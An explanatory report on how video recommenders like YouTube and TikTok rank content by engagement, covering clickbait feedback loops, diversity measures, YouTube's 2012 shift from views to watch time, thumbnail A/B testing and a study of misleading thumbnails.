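# Clickbait cycles in video recommendation: how engagement ranking rewards sensational and narrow content, and how large the effect is

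## How video recommenders rank, and what a clickbait cycle is

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. It fills YouTube's home page and the column of suggestions beside a playing video, and it supplies almost all of the clips in TikTok's stream. The predicted responses are called engagement, which means any recorded behaviour that a platform counts as success, such as clicks, minutes watched, likes and shares.

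Clickbait is a thumbnail or title that wins clicks by promising more than the video delivers, or something different. In a clickbait cycle, a misleading thumbnail draws clicks, which raise the video's predicted engagement, so the recommender shows it to more people. Because platforms pay creators largely by audience size, creators then make more videos in the same style. People who worry about this cycle usually worry about narrowness too. A recommender that shows viewers more of what held their attention before might confine each viewer to a few subjects, or push everyone towards the same hits. The two concerns involve some of the same mechanisms, but they are separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

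### Retrieval, then scoring

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which describes live experiments on YouTube, reports that the platform has on the order of a billion users and a hundred million videos. Nobody can run an elaborate model over that many videos each time someone opens an app, so engineers split the work into two stages.

A fast, rough step called retrieval cuts the catalogue to a short list of candidates. *Multimodal Topic Learning for Video Recommendation* (2020) describes a simple version. The system sorts every video into queues by topic, counts which topics appear most in the viewer's recent clicks, and takes the top videos from the matching queues, a few hundred in all. This could narrow what a person sees, since the system doesn't draw from the queues for topics the viewer has never clicked.

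Most large platforms now retrieve videos with a pair of neural networks. One network turns the platform's data about the viewer into a list of numbers, *p*, and the other turns each video into a list of the same length, *q*. The match between them is the inner product *p · q*, which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use films as an example. One entry might run from comedy to drama and another from horror to romance, though in practice the dimensions come from the viewing data and nobody labels them.

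A slower and more accurate model then scores the remaining videos. It can be slower because it handles hundreds of videos rather than millions (*A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, 2025). Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, describe YouTube as still running separate retrieval and ranking models, but a recommender does not need this division. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) covers a newer family of "generative" recommenders, in which each video has a code made of a few tokens and one model generates the code of the next video directly. These systems also base their predictions on past behaviour, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

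The ranking model does not produce one number called relevance. It estimates several responses at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, list some of the estimates YouTube makes for a video: the probability of a click, a save, a like or a dismissal, and the expected watch time. On the home page the probability of a click sits at the centre, and many of the other estimates are conditional on it (the chance of a like, *given* a click). Something then has to merge these into a single order. The textbook way is a weighted sum:

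score = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(like) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

The clearest public example is X, formerly Twitter, which is only partly a video platform. Its published code (X, 2026) predicts the probability of fifteen kinds of action for each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply about 5 and a share by copied link about 20.

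An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights, here 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks first, although fewer people would like it. If the platform valued likes over replies and swapped the two weights, A would rank well ahead of B with the same predictions. A post that starts arguments, and so gets many replies but few likes, would do well under the first set of weights and badly under the second.

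Platforms differ in how they set the weights. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* that companies mostly set them by hand, using formulas they adjust from experience. Their employer, the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, replaced its formula with a learned model, which increased time spent in the app by 1.39%. YouTube also feeds its predictions into a learned policy, so the weighted sum is a simplification of how it ranks videos.

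The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains, in discussing the boost that Twitter gave to paying subscribers, that doubling a post's score may multiply its reach by much less than two, or by much more. Reach also depends on how users respond to the post and how the system then reacts to those responses. Measuring the size of the effect therefore requires an experiment, because it can't be determined from the code alone.

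In the last step, the platform logs what it showed and what people did, and trains the next version of the model on that log, so new recommendations depend on how people reacted to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues report that YouTube generates billions of training examples or more every day and trains each model on several weeks of them.

### A page of thumbnails and a feed that plays

How a viewer signals interest depends on the interface. YouTube's home page is a grid of thumbnails. An impression is one showing of a thumbnail and title to one viewer, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. A video plays in full only after the viewer chooses it, so a thoughtful documentary with a dull thumbnail gets no watch time from people who scroll past. Viewers click on a deceptive thumbnail before they can judge the video itself.

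A short-video feed such as TikTok, Kuaishou or YouTube Shorts removes that choice. The next clip starts at once, and the viewer rejects it by swiping. Without thumbnails to mislead viewers, clickbait in the strict sense hardly arises. The closest equivalent is a clip whose first few seconds promise something that never comes. Findings from these feeds can therefore be direct evidence about sensational or narrow content, but they apply to misleading thumbnails only by analogy.

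Feeds also give less clear evidence of what people want. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work on YouTube Shorts, note in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that a long watch may mean enjoyment or passivity, while a short one may mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. Watch time and completion, the fraction of a video watched, can also rank the same clips differently, and neither ranking shows which clip the viewer preferred. If a viewer watches all of a 30-second clip and one minute of a three-minute clip, the second ranks higher by watch time, but the first ranks higher by completion, at 100% against 33%.

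Chang and colleagues call the distance between recorded behaviour and actual preference the measurement gap. To correct for it, they use a baseline model to predict how much of a viewer's response follows from the clip's length, the viewer's general habits and the session, and a second model to account for the rest. The second model also separates the strength of a reaction from its direction, so that watching and pressing "like" is treated differently from watching and pressing "dislike". The ranking score leaves out a viewer's general readiness to react, because that alone is not evidence of preference. In live tests the change raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment on Shorts by 2.67%. Crude engagement ranking is therefore not a fair description of the largest platforms in 2026, though the same result implies that YouTube's previous system produced less enjoyment than it could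 have.

### Three routes round the loop

In a feedback loop, recommendations shape behaviour, which then shapes later recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues treat the recommender, the viewers and the creators as three systems that react to one another, and the loop can run through any of them.

A recommender's training data includes responses only to videos the platform showed. If nobody clicked a video, viewers may not have wanted it, or they may not have seen it. Videos near the top of a page also get more clicks than equally good ones further down. This leads to popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to over-recommend popular items because it has more data on them.

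A recommender can wrongly stop showing a video even when viewers' tastes and creators' behavior haven't changed. Suppose 5% of viewers would click on each of two videos. The platform has shown the first 10,000 times and has around 500 clicks to learn from. It has shown the second 20 times, and there is a 36% chance that none of those impressions produced a click. If none did, a model trained on that record may predict very few clicks for the second video. The platform may then stop showing it, so no new data will arrive to correct the mistake.

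Li and colleagues describe this problem in YouTube's retrieval models, which have relied on statistics about which videos people watch together. These statistics are scarce for all but the most popular videos. Letting videos with similar content share data partly solves the problem. When YouTube did this in its home-page ranking, click-through rates on three measures of fresh content rose by 0.59% to 1.11%. Better prediction cannot remove the whole imbalance, however, because attention concentrates at the top of any list. As De Pasquale and colleagues observe, a tiny difference in score can therefore become a large difference in audience, even when every score is right.

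The cycle can also run through viewers' tastes, since people may come to like what they repeatedly watch. A person who is shown a run of chess videos may be a chess enthusiast by the end of the month, and more chess videos will then be a good recommendation. This route is the hardest to observe because the viewing log looks the same whether the person's taste changed or only the recommendations did. If the chess videos disappeared from the home page and the viewer searched for them, that would suggest a new taste. If the viewer returned to the old mix without noticing, the recommender had changed only which videos were easy to find.

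A clickbait cycle can also work through creators, who can see which videos find an audience and copy them. De Pasquale and colleagues say that creators move towards formats and topics known to draw engagement, for instance because they are emotionally charged, sensational or easy to share. This changes which videos get made, so even people who never click on clickbait find less of anything else. The usual experiment, in which a platform gives half its viewers a different ranking for a few weeks, doesn't measure this effect, because both halves still choose from the same catalogue and any changes creators have made to it affect both.

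### What has to hold for a clickbait cycle

A full clickbait cycle occurs only when the metric rewards bait, viewers do not punish it enough, and creators respond.

Platforms partly choose whether their ranking metric rewards clickbait. In 2012, YouTube switched from counting views to counting watch time to try to stop rewarding clicks that led to little viewing. Later measures go further. Li and colleagues judge their work by "satisfied engagement", which combines prolonged watching with likes and saves. Zhang and colleagues report as a success that one home-page experiment cut what they call low-quality impressions by 0.64%. X seems to be trying something more direct. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code in December 2026, Mick says X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks and has written a rule that gives these posts no points for them. Mick could not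 confirm that the rule was switched on.

Viewers can punish bait by leaving early, pressing "dislike" or "not interested", or avoiding the channel afterwards. The penalty has to outweigh what the bait gained, and the weights on negative feedback can be large. According to Mick, X multiplies the predicted probability of "not interested" by −55.72 and that of a like by 0.708, so a one-percentage-point rise in the first cancels a rise of about 79 points in the second. But most people who feel cheated by a video press nothing, and a viewer who regrets one video may still click the next thumbnail of the same kind.

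Finally, creators have to notice that the ranking rewards bait and be willing to make it. Some will not, because they depend on their reputation or sell something to a loyal audience. If the metric favours bait and viewers tolerate it but creators do not react, the platform will amplify existing bait by spreading it more widely. This may still be harmful, but it is not self-reinforcing.

Recommendations can become narrow without clickbait, as when a viewer's home page fills up with honest, well-made videos about trains. Much of the best causal evidence on recommenders concerns variety or political slant, because researchers can measure those far more easily than whether a video matches its title and thumbnail. That evidence is therefore only indirect evidence about clickbait.

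### Individual and collective diversity

"Less variety" can mean a drop in individual diversity, which is how varied one person's consumption is, or in collective diversity, which is how widely everyone's combined consumption is spread over the available items. The two can move in opposite directions, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of squared market shares:

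HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where *s*ᵢ is the share of all viewing that goes to item *i*. If everyone watches a single title the index is 1. If viewing is spread evenly over *n* titles it is 1/*n*. A higher value means more concentration.

If four viewers each watch two titles that nobody else watches, each of the eight titles has 1/8 of the views, and the HHI is 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125. If all four later watch the same three titles, each title has 1/3 of the twelve views, and the HHI is 3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.33.

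| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Titles each person watches | 2 | 3 |
| Titles the group watches | 8 | 3 |
| Titles any two people have in common | 0 | 3 |
| HHI of the group's viewing | 0.125 | 0.33 |

Each of the four viewers now watches a wider range of titles than before, but the group's overall range has narrowed, with five titles losing their whole audience. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when it simulated shoppers and recommenders using Amazon purchase data.

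The term homogenisation, meaning a fall in variety, is therefore unclear unless we specify whether the variety is in one person's viewing, everyone's combined viewing, or the videos creators make. The result also depends on whether we count titles or subjects. Suppose the eight earlier titles were all football matches, and the later three are a football match, a cookery lesson and a news report. The group's viewing became more concentrated by title but less concentrated by subject, with the subject HHI falling from 1 to 0.33.

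### Compared with what?

A viewing log reflects both what the platform offered and what the viewer wanted. Suppose 60% of what a man watches on YouTube is about cars. The recommender may have steered him there, or he may have already loved cars and the recommender learned this from his viewing. The log would look the same in both cases. To say that the recommender caused any of this viewing, a researcher needs the counterfactual, which is what the same man would have watched under a different recommender or none. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they approximate it by randomly assigning viewers to different systems or by using automated accounts that watch according to fixed rules.

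Researchers also have to choose what to compare the current ranking with, and that choice can change whether the ranking appears to raise or lower sensational viewing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the videos people watch under the current ranking are sensational. The share would be 15% with no algorithm, when people use only search and subscriptions, 25% under an older algorithm that ranked by clicks, and 5% in a random feed. The current ranking then raises the share by 5 percentage points compared with no algorithm, lowers it by 5 compared with the older algorithm, and raises it by 15 compared with the random feed.

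Each baseline suits a different question. Platforms' own tests nearly always compare a new version with the previous one, so they can't be used to judge engagement ranking as such. They can detect a change of a tenth of a percent because they are so large, often with tens of millions of people in each arm at YouTube. The "no algorithm" baseline is closest to what critics usually have in mind, but viewers without recommendations still follow links from friends and other sites, and those links are biased too. A random feed shows how far the ranking departs from the catalogue, but nobody would use such a service, and the catalogue already includes videos that creators made to suit earlier rankings.

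*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, 2026) simulated online shopping and music streaming with recommenders that retrain at intervals. Individual consumption could become more varied when simulated users followed recommendations more often. But when that rate was held constant, individual diversity fell steadily over time under every recommender tested. A study that compares heavy and light users of recommendations at one moment could therefore find more variety among the heavy users even while every user's consumption was becoming less varied.

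## YouTube's 2012 change from counting views to counting watch time

In 2011 and early 2012, YouTube went through a complete clickbait cycle. Its ranking metric rewarded clickbait, viewers' complaints did not reduce it, and creators noticed and made more. YouTube then changed the metric. The episode is unusually well documented, but most of the evidence comes from press interviews and the company's own statements.

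### The reply girls

At the time, YouTube users could post a video as a response to someone else's. LA Weekly reported in June 2012 that YouTube put these responses almost automatically at the top of the suggestions beside the original, so anyone who responded to a popular video could reach its audience. Fruzsina Eördögh's February 2012 Daily Dot article, *YouTube or boob tube?*, described creators copying every tag (the keywords an uploader attaches to a video) from a popular video so that YouTube would list theirs as related.

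Alejandra Gaitan opened a YouTube channel called thereplygirl in July 2011. Her thumbnails showed her in a low-cut top, and in the videos she talked about whatever was popular that day. The press called her and her imitators "reply girls". According to Eördögh, they often made little sense and sometimes had plainly not watched the video they were replying to. Viewers who clicked hoping for sexual content or discussion of the original video were mostly disappointed.

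Before the 2012 change, YouTube's ranking rewarded clicks. Will Video for Food, a blog about online video, reproduced a forum post in which a YouTube employee explained a major change to the suggestions in August 2011. The new system favoured videos with high engagement, which YouTube measured "primarily" by click-through rate and, to a lesser extent, by time spent watching.

Viewers tried to punish the videos by pressing "dislike", but this seems to have helped the videos instead. HuffPost's *YouTube's 'Reply Girls'* quotes Max Read of Gawker, who wrote that mass dislikes pushed a video further up the related list. Read noted that this made some sense, because a politician's reply to an opponent may attract thousands of dislikes and still be relevant. Gaitan told Eördögh, in *Confessions of a reply girl*, that hostile comments helped her in the same way, and that some people who hated her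 had subscribed and came back every day to leave more.

YouTube shared advertising revenue with creators, so they earned money from views. Megan Lee Heart, the most successful reply girl, told LA Weekly that a million views paid roughly $2,000. At that rate, the 47 million views she had by June 2012 would be worth about $94,000. Gaitan said she had been making about $15,000 a month from at least five videos a day. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 million views Eördögh reported for her channel in late February, which at Heart's rate would have earned about $24,000 over seven months. Eördögh's *Why YouTube's reply girls are here to stay* reports that other YouTubers guessed Heart made between $10,000 and $40,000 a month at her peak. YouTube barred its partners from disclosing their earnings, so outsiders could not check these figures. The lower ones look more believable, but even those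 were a good income for videos that took a few minutes to film.

By early 2012 roughly a dozen women, along with some automated accounts, were making reply videos, and each woman posted between five and fifteen a day. The women learned from one another. Heart, for example, watched other reply girls' videos to see which thumbnails got clicks, then gave her own a neon arrow pointing at her chest and words such as "FAIL" in yellow capitals. Reply videos also affected viewers who never clicked on them. Yogscast, a video-game channel that published its stories in episodes, complained that reply videos had taken the places where its audience used to find the other episodes.

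### What changed in March 2012

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* announced in March 2012 that time watched would become the main signal for choosing suggested videos, though clicks would still count. The new ranking took effect mid-month, and YouTube began extending it to search results in October.

Accounts differ on how far the reply girls caused the change. A YouTube spokesman told Eördögh on 1 March that the company was treating them as spam, and she presented the new algorithm as a response to them in *The end is nigh for YouTube's reply girls*. But Cristos Goodrow, the engineering director in charge, told WNYC Studios that his team had been working on the algorithm since 2011 to address a wider problem. He gave the example of a video whose thumbnail showed a boxer being knocked out, when the video only showed someone talking about the fight.

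The change should hurt bait because watch time per impression is the click-through rate times the average minutes watched. A thumbnail can raise the first number, but viewers who feel cheated bring down the second. Here is an invented comparison over 1,000 impressions each:

| | Bait | Honest video |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 10% | 4% |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average viewing per click | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
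| Total watch time | 17 minutes | 120 minutes |

The clickbait video wins by two and a half to one when ranked by clicks, but loses by seven to one when ranked by watch time. It would tie on watch time if it held viewers for 72 seconds instead of 10, whether or not they ever got what the thumbnail promised. Ranking by watch time therefore penalises clickbait that people abandon, but still lets creators use misleading thumbnails on videos that keep people watching.

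### Whether clickbait fell

YouTube's own evidence mostly concerns views and minutes watched. Goodrow said in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that daily views immediately fell by about 20%, while just as many people visited the site and watch time rose. By May, the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. He also remembered a call from a creator who had quit his job to make videos Goodrow considered misleading and could no longer pay his mortgage.

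We would expect views to fall if people were clicking on less clickbait, but also if YouTube had started suggesting longer videos, since people can watch fewer of them in an evening. The rise from one minute to four also covers a year in which YouTube made at least one other large change to its suggestions.

The nearest thing to an outside check on the change is a test by Gaitan, one of the reply girls. She kept posting replies for two weeks and gave her results to Eördögh for *YouTube’s traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*. Her videos still appeared beside popular ones, but for one to five hours instead of one or two days. Her views fell from the hundreds of thousands to barely 1,000. The change also affected YouTubers who had nothing to do with replies. Kaleb Nation reported losing at least 15% of his traffic, while Joe Penna gained 15%.

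Heart told LA Weekly that her income was "down around 800 percent", which can't be literally true but presumably means it had collapsed. The new ranking was only one possible cause. Machinima, the network through which she earned her advertising money, had ended her contract, and Eördögh reported that she would get nothing for her videos after 30 March unless another network took her on. YouTube had also begun to treat reply videos as spam, so it is unclear how much of the damage the ranking caused, even for the people it was supposed to hurt most.

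Reply girls also returned to the recommendations. At the end of April, Eördögh's *Reply girls return* found videos by Heart and a newcomer beside trending videos again, this time because their tags repeated the original video's title many times. Heart's new channel reached 766,000 views in little more than a week. Her old one had averaged somewhat over a million a week between August and February, so she had recovered perhaps half her former pace while uploading clips less than two minutes long. A better ranking rule probably couldn't fix this alone, because the tags were still getting her videos onto the list of candidates. Heart closed her account soon afterwards, and YouTube abolished video responses in September 2013, according to The Daily Dot.

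Nobody outside the company seems to have counted misleading thumbnails among YouTube's recommendations before and after March 2012. The change very likely hurt the crudest clickbait, because a video that viewers quickly abandon earns little watch time, and Gaitan's experience is consistent with this. We don't know how much clickbait viewers saw overall or how much it fell.

### What watch time rewards instead

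Creators quickly saw that ranking by watch time might favor longer videos. YouTube replied in August 2012 that longer videos don't automatically benefit, because it is harder to keep people watching them, and that shortening a video to raise the percentage watched wouldn't help either. Its goal was to lengthen the viewing session, including whatever people watched next.

Ranking by watch time can favor a padded video even when most viewers find it too long. Someone who watches 90% of a tight five-minute video spends four and a half minutes on it, while someone who gives up 40% of the way through a padded twenty-minute version spends eight. Watch time can also understate interest in short videos, since someone who finishes a one-minute clip might happily have watched ten minutes. In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues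 (2024) try to correct for this by estimating how long each viewer would have watched if the video had been long enough.

A creator can also increase watch time by promising something in the title and withholding it until the last minute, which makes the viewers who wait for it look very engaged. Compulsive viewing increases watch time too, even though people wish they hadn't kept watching. YouTube has a commercial reason to tolerate both, because it can show more advertisements in longer sessions.

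Goodrow conceded much of this in a 2021 essay for YouTube. "Not all watchtime is equal", he wrote, and admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company responded by measuring "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's, and checks the predictions against responses it left out of the training.

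Surveys can identify viewers who sat through ten minutes of padding and resented it. They are less effective at detecting compulsive viewing, because a viewer can enjoy each video and still regret spending the evening watching. They also don't detect deception that viewers believe. Goodrow pointed out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

### From minutes to satisfaction

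YouTube's engineers moved towards this position gradually. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a system that still aimed for watch time. It explained that ranking by clicks tends to favour "deceptive videos that the user does not complete" (quoted in The Morning Paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016).

They trained the ranking model on impressions that had led to a click and impressions that had not, and weighted each click by the time the viewer then spent watching. The last step of the model is a logistic regression, which would normally learn the odds of a click, that is, clicks divided by non-clicks. With the weights, it learns this:

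odds = total minutes watched ÷ impressions without a click

Most impressions don't lead to a click, so the result is close to the minutes watched per impression. For the honest video in the table, it is 120 ÷ 960 = 0.125, compared with the true figure of 0.12. For the bait, it is 16.7 ÷ 900, or about 0.019. The engineers acknowledged that they rarely observed whether viewers were satisfied and had to rely on noisier signals.

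A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked in the ranking model for the "up next" list. The model predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings, then multiplies the predictions together using weights that engineers tune by hand. In live tests, a network design that let each prediction draw on its own mix of shared components raised survey ratings by 3.07% and the engagement measure by 0.45%. An ordinary network that used the same amount of computation raised them by 1.89% and 0.1%.

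The same team, Kumthekar and colleagues, tried to correct for the extra clicks that videos get from being near the top of a list. They added a small side network that takes a video's position and the viewer's device as inputs and learns how much of the response these account for. The main network learns the rest. When the system ranks new videos, it leaves the position blank, so past placement no longer counts in a video's favour. This raised engagement by 0.24%, whereas feeding position into the main network as an ordinary input lowered it by 0.07%. The company ran these experiments itself and did not measure clickbait or how widely views were spread.

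In some cases YouTube has overruled predicted engagement. Goodrow wrote that in 2015, three years after the switch to watch time, the company noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. Over the next two and a half months, watch time was 0.5% higher than it would have been without the demotions. If that figure is right, a system built to increase watch time had been promoting videos that reduced it. Possibly the model predicted how long people would watch a video after seeing its thumbnail, but did not account for annoyance that made them use YouTube less over the following weeks.

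In January 2019 YouTube said it would also reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation such as fake cures. The change covered less than 1% of videos, and the company later reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is mainly evidence about misinformation, although the human evaluators who score a video's authority also ask whether it delivers on its promise. Mozilla, which campaigns on the issue, called the change a small step in the right direction and accused YouTube of a long history of dismissing independent researchers.

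In the 2019 announcement, YouTube also made its most direct claim about clickbait. It said it had responded to viewers' frustration with misleading titles by ranking for satisfaction, and that it now recommended such videos less often, but it gave no figure. In 2026, YouTube's engineers still describe their goal in similar terms, as "satisfied engagement", and on Shorts they now try to separate enjoyment from mere watching. The company still uses broader engagement to judge its designs. Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube moved to fewer, larger thumbnails on the desktop home page after tests in which long videos gained attention and engagement.

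### Outside evidence since the change

Independent researchers have confirmed that at least one form of negative feedback now works. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes an audit in which researchers filled accounts' home pages with videos on one topic, then tried to remove them. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, where the reply girls had flourished. Of the American users surveyed, 44% didn't know the button existed.

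Clicks have remained important since the change. Linus Wilson's *Clickbait Works!* used data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018 and found that click-through rate was by far the best predictor of how many views a new video got from recommendations. The title overstates this result, because a high click-through rate can come from an honest thumbnail that people like, and it produces more views from the same number of impressions even if the ranking ignores it. Still, a ranking based on watch time per impression does reward clicks. Doubling the click-through rate raises a video's score as much as doubling the time people watch after clicking, and changing a thumbnail is usually much less work than making a better video.

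Videos with misleading thumbnails can still spread widely. Android Authority's *Did YouTube's algorithm break?* (2025) describes a video with a sexual AI-generated thumbnail that YouTube briefly recommended to a wide range of users, including minors and people searching for unrelated things. It reached 3.9 million views. The video lasted 16 seconds and contained nothing explicit, so each click could add very little watch time.

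## Thumbnail testing and the measured extent of misleading thumbnails

YouTube gives creators a tool for A/B testing thumbnails. It shows different versions to different viewers at the same time and compares the results. The tool picks the winner by watch time, so it applies the idea behind the 2012 change of metric to a single video's thumbnail.

### How a test works

According to YouTube's help page *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, creators can test up to three titles, three thumbnails or three combinations of the two for a video. They set up the test on a computer in YouTube Studio, the site for managing a channel. YouTube runs all the versions over the same period, which lasts from a few days to two weeks. The advertising trade site PPC Land reports that each version appears equally often and that YouTube compares them by watch time per impression.

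If one version is ahead by a statistically significant margin, YouTube labels it "Winner" and then shows it to everyone. Otherwise YouTube reports "Performed Same" or "Inconclusive" and keeps the version the creator uploaded first. Creators can overrule any of these results. They can't test Shorts, private videos or videos for children.

YouTube says it chooses by watch time because a good title and thumbnail also help people avoid clicking on the wrong video. Many tools from other companies choose by click-through rate instead, and they show the versions one after another. Showing them in sequence can distort the comparison, because a new video's first impressions tend to go to people who already know the channel, which gives the first thumbnail a friendlier audience.

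Tests on small channels will often produce no winner, because most impressions lead to no viewing, which makes watch time per impression noisy. Suppose 4% of impressions lead to a click, and viewing time after a click has a mean of six minutes and a standard deviation of about the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference at the 5% significance level, a creator would need around 77,000 impressions for each thumbnail. Detecting a 50% difference would take about 4,000. Most creators can therefore find out whether a drastically different thumbnail helps, but not whether a small refinement does. YouTube advises them to test versions that differ a lot.

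### When a misleading thumbnail wins

Suppose thumbnail A has a click-through rate of 4% and its viewers stay for an average of 6 minutes. It earns 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 minutes per impression. Thumbnail B, on the same video, promises something the video doesn't contain and raises the click-through rate to 8%. If its viewers stay for *t* minutes on average, B wins when

0.08 × *t* > 0.24, which means *t* > 3

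B can therefore lose almost half of the viewing time per click and still win. More generally, a thumbnail that multiplies the click-through rate by *k* wins if the average viewing time per click stays above 1/*k* of its previous value.

Three minutes may sound like a long time for people to watch a video that deceived them. But the average also includes people who were interested in the video anyway, and they may click on B and watch for six minutes as before. In that case B wins even if everyone it deceived leaves after 30 seconds:

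| Per 1,000 impressions | Interested viewers, 6 minutes each | Deceived viewers, 30 seconds each | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 240 minutes |
| B, if all the interested viewers still click | 40 | 40 | 260 minutes |
| B, if half of them no longer click | 20 | 60 | 150 minutes |

Each deceived viewer adds half a minute to B's total watch time, and the test does not penalize B for annoying them. A misleading thumbnail loses only if it puts off people who would have watched the video, or makes them leave sooner. For example, a chess lesson with a thumbnail about a celebrity scandal would put off chess players. If the thumbnail promised a trick that wins every game, chess players would probably still click, and so would many other people. The watch-time rule therefore works better against thumbnails about the wrong subject than against thumbnails that exaggerate the right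 one.

Thumbnail B could win the test and still do badly in recommendations, because YouTube's ranking also takes account of dissatisfaction, while the help page mentions only watch time as the basis for choosing a winner. A test also ends within two weeks and covers one video, so if viewers who felt cheated ignore the channel's next ten videos, the lost views don't affect B's result.

### From thumbnails to openings

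YouTube began piloting thumbnail tests with creators in 2023. In April 2024 it still expected the full launch that summer, which is probably why its later announcements disagree about whether the feature dates from 2023 or 2024. At an event in September 2025, YouTube said creators had used thumbnail testing over 15 million times and announced title tests (YouTube, 2025). Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Title A/B Testing Rolls Out Globally To Creators* reported that YouTube opened title tests in December to every creator with access to its advanced features.

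YouTube said in a September 2026 announcement that title and thumbnail experiments totaled more than 40 million (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Next Year, YouTube Will Allow Testing Different Versions of the Same Video*). These experiments could probably show how often misleading thumbnails win and by how much, but YouTube doesn't seem to have published that analysis.

In July 2026 YouTube began letting members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos, upload their own thumbnails for Shorts. It also added a thumbnail generator for longer videos to Ask Studio, its chatbot for creators. According to PPC Land, creators can't run A/B tests on the Shorts thumbnails. A YouTube manager said in 2025 that 99.9% of Shorts views came from the feed, which shows no thumbnails, so creators have little to gain from misleading ones. The generator may matter more, since it lets creators make a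 drastically different version with almost no effort. It works from the video's transcript, which should help creators who want an accurate thumbnail, but they can also ask it to change the result.

YouTube will next let creators test the videos themselves, by uploading up to three cuts to see which "hook", or opening, performs best. Heer expects this in 2027 and reports that an AI system will check that the cuts are similar enough. Thumbnail tests mostly help creators get more clicks, while tests of openings would help them keep people watching after the click. An honest creator could use the results to get to the point faster, but one with a misleading thumbnail could use them to find the opening that keeps deceived viewers waiting longest.

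*Neal Mohan bets YouTube's future on brand deals and 35-country affiliates* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators fear the new tests will make channels more alike in what they produce. This is plausible if the same few openings win everywhere, but audiences differ between channels, so the tests might equally lead creators in different directions.

### A collection of misleading thumbnails

YouTube's policy forbids thumbnails that lead viewers to expect "something that's not in the video". The company can remove the thumbnail or, in severe cases, close the channel. It finds offenders through viewers' reports and automatic detection.

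To test whether AI models could do this job, Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, collected YouTube videos from Brazil, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Pakistan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They searched for popular terms through connections that made them appear to be in each country. They also searched for single characters, such as a full stop, because they had found by accident that these searches returned many misleading videos. They added videos suggested beside the ones they opened, since YouTube tends to suggest more misleading videos alongside a misleading one.

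The researchers aimed to find 200 videos with misleading thumbnails and 200 without in each country. Two annotators compared every thumbnail with its video, looking for exaggeration, false promises or a different subject, but allowed minor exaggeration. The researchers dropped videos on which the annotators disagreed, along with some that were unavailable or couldn't be processed, which left 2,843. Of these, 1,359 had misleading thumbnails, and those videos had over 7.6 billion views in total.

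That is 48% of the sample, but it doesn't measure the share across YouTube as a whole, because the researchers set out to collect equal numbers of each kind.

The view count shows that misleading thumbnails can reach very large audiences. *ThumbnailTruth* (Naveed, Uzmi and Qazi, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the ten most popular misleading videos each had more than 100 million views, so those ten account for at least an eighth of the total. We can't tell how many of the views came from the deception, because a video about a famous footballer, for example, might have attracted millions of people with an honest thumbnail too.

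Naveed and colleagues also found that 65 videos disappeared over seven weeks. That is 4.8% of the misleading videos if all 65 were misleading, and the researchers consider it evidence that YouTube enforces its policy inefficiently. At that rate, about 30% would disappear in a year, which is not negligible. But they don't report whether YouTube or the uploaders took the videos down, or how many honest videos disappear in the same time. Their count would also miss cases in which YouTube removed a thumbnail and left the video up.

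The age of the videos is better evidence of weak enforcement. The misleading ones had been online for an average of 442 days, and the ten most popular for 924. This shows that some very popular videos with misleading thumbnails stayed up for years. It doesn't show what share YouTube misses, because a sample collected at one moment leaves out the videos it has already caught.

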